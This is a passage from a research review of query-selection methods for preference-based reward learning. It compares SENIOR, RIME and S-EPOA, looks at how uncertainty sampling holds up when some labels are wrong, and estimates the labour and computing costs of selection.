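The third step is flawed because the main axis is the same whether the hand moves out or back along a line. The rule can therefore treat a push and a pull as the same motion, although a person would easily tell them apart.

When Ni and colleagues added SENIOR to Meta-Reward-Net, the success rate on six simulated tasks, averaged over five runs, rose from 54% to 97%. On Door Lock, this version reached nearly 100% with 250 labels, while the other systems needed at least 1,000. These results reflect both SENIOR's query rule and its exploration bonus. The query rule also helped by itself, but the team shows that gain only as learning curves.

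However, all the labels came from a scripted teacher, for which every pair is equally easy to compare. The gain from SENIOR's queries must therefore come from something other than ease of judgement. Clips with more movement may cover more of the task. Ni and colleagues also ran the trained policies on a real robot arm, where SENIOR succeeded in 60% to 100% of attempts on four tasks, but this tested how well the policies transferred from simulation. Nobody has tested whether people find SENIOR's queries easier to judge.

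Ni and colleagues also tested SENIOR's query rule and QPA on two tasks with 10% of the labels wrong. SENIOR's performance fell sharply on both. They describe QPA's results inconsistently, reporting both a dramatic fall and a higher success rate on one of the tasks. The test therefore doesn't establish which rule handles wrong labels better.

### Selection when some labels are wrong

Most work on wrong labels tries to repair them after the teacher has answered. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) starts from *B-Pref*'s finding that 10% wrong labels can severely damage performance. Its method ignores labels that strongly contradict the reward model's prediction and reverses those that contradict it most. In the settings that Mu, Luan and colleagues used for RIME, a label is reversed if the reward model gave that answer a probability below 1 in 1,000.

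This filtering method seems badly suited to queries chosen by entropy sampling. If the model predicts 50:50, a right answer and a wrong answer are equally surprising, so the filter can't distinguish them. It can detect a wrong label only when the model was already confident.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) provides some support for this concern. It tests errors that depend on the behaviour in the clips, including how close the two clips are in quality. Existing filters had difficulty detecting such errors, and in some settings a leading noise-resistant method learned significantly worse. Like the RIME paper, it tests ways of learning from faulty labels, not ways of selecting queries.

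S-EPOA changes how queries are selected. Its agent first learns a set of distinct behaviours, called skills. It then favours pairs that the reward models disagree about and that come from skills with different predicted returns. On Quadruped-run, with a teacher that answered close queries at random, this rule did better than selecting by disagreement alone.

The teacher in that experiment was unusually harsh, though, because it answered at random whenever the full trajectories behind the clips had similar returns, even if the clips were clearly different. On four tasks, under its strictest setting, it could distinguish only 24% to 36% of the pairs chosen by disagreement. Half of its random answers would be wrong, so about 32% to 38% of all the labels would be wrong, compared with 26% to 36% for the skill-based rule. On the two Quadruped tasks, the share of wrong labels differed by less than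 2 points between the rules, so fewer wrong labels can explain only part of the skill-based rule's advantage there.

The most careful comparison of uncertainty and random selection under wrong labels comes from ordinary classification. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) tested both on three tabular datasets, with 100 paired runs per condition and 20 to 120 labels. The uncertainty rule picked the examples whose predictions were closest to 50:50, as entropy sampling does. With correct labels, it beat random selection on all three datasets by 1.1 to 1.8 points of accuracy, averaged over the learning curve. An experiment with only five runs would probably not have detected gains this small.

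Uy then added errors at rates of up to 30%, either at random or mostly on difficult examples. Uncertainty sampling kept its average advantage throughout. Errors on difficult examples reduced the advantage more than random errors did, but only on one of the three datasets. When Uy matched the number of wrong labels that the learner received, he found no evidence that errors on difficult examples did extra harm. Where they had done more harm, the cause seemed to be that the learner collected more wrong labels.

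These results suggest that difficult questions don't necessarily cancel the benefit of uncertainty sampling. But Uy used a simple classifier that started with 20 correct labels, and there was no agent to exploit its mistakes. The benefit also depended on the performance metric. On one dataset with correct labels, uncertainty sampling raised balanced accuracy by 1.1 points but lowered average precision, which measures how well the classifier ranks examples, by 2.2 points.

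The closest evidence in reward learning comes from Zhou and Biyik. In their study, active selection helped an ensemble even when a scripted teacher made errors, but it helped no method when the labels were crowd-sourced.

### What selection costs

Selection is worthwhile if the labels it saves are worth more than the extra computing and waiting. The price of a label varies widely. If a person earns $15 an hour and judges a pair of clips in four seconds, each label costs under two cents, and saving a third of 1,000 labels is worth about $6. If an expert earns $60 an hour and needs five minutes per comparison, saving the same number of labels is worth about $1,700.

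Plain disagreement sampling adds little computation for simulated robots, because their reward models are small. Methods that use more training to find better queries are harder to justify. At $2 an hour, IDRL's 60 extra hours of computing would cost $120, and saving a third of its labels would spare the teacher only half an hour.

Methods that look for distinguishable pairs also need extra training or practice. In CLARIFY, the network that maps the clips trains for 20,000 steps at the start and 2,000 more after each batch of labels, while the reward model gets 50 updates. S-EPOA uses 500,000 to a million practice steps to learn its skills, compared with 9,000 steps of exploration in PEBBLE. At 50 steps in 1.5 seconds, a physical robot would need more than eight hours for a million steps and under five minutes for 9,000.

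If the system asks one question at a time, the teacher has to wait while the reward models retrain, and paying for that wait can cost more than the computing. If retraining takes ten seconds and answering takes four, each label uses 14 seconds of paid time instead of four. Asking questions in batches removes most of the wait but brings back the problem of near-identical questions.

Unanswered queries also take the teacher's time, but researchers often leave them out of the label budget. If disagreement sampling halves the share of queries that a teacher can answer, as it may have done in *CLARIFY*'s scripted tests, each usable label takes twice as many queries. A rule would then have to save more than half the labels to reduce the total number of queries, and the largest saving in Pace and colleagues' table was 42%. A study with paid teachers should therefore report their total time, including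 time spent on queries they skip.
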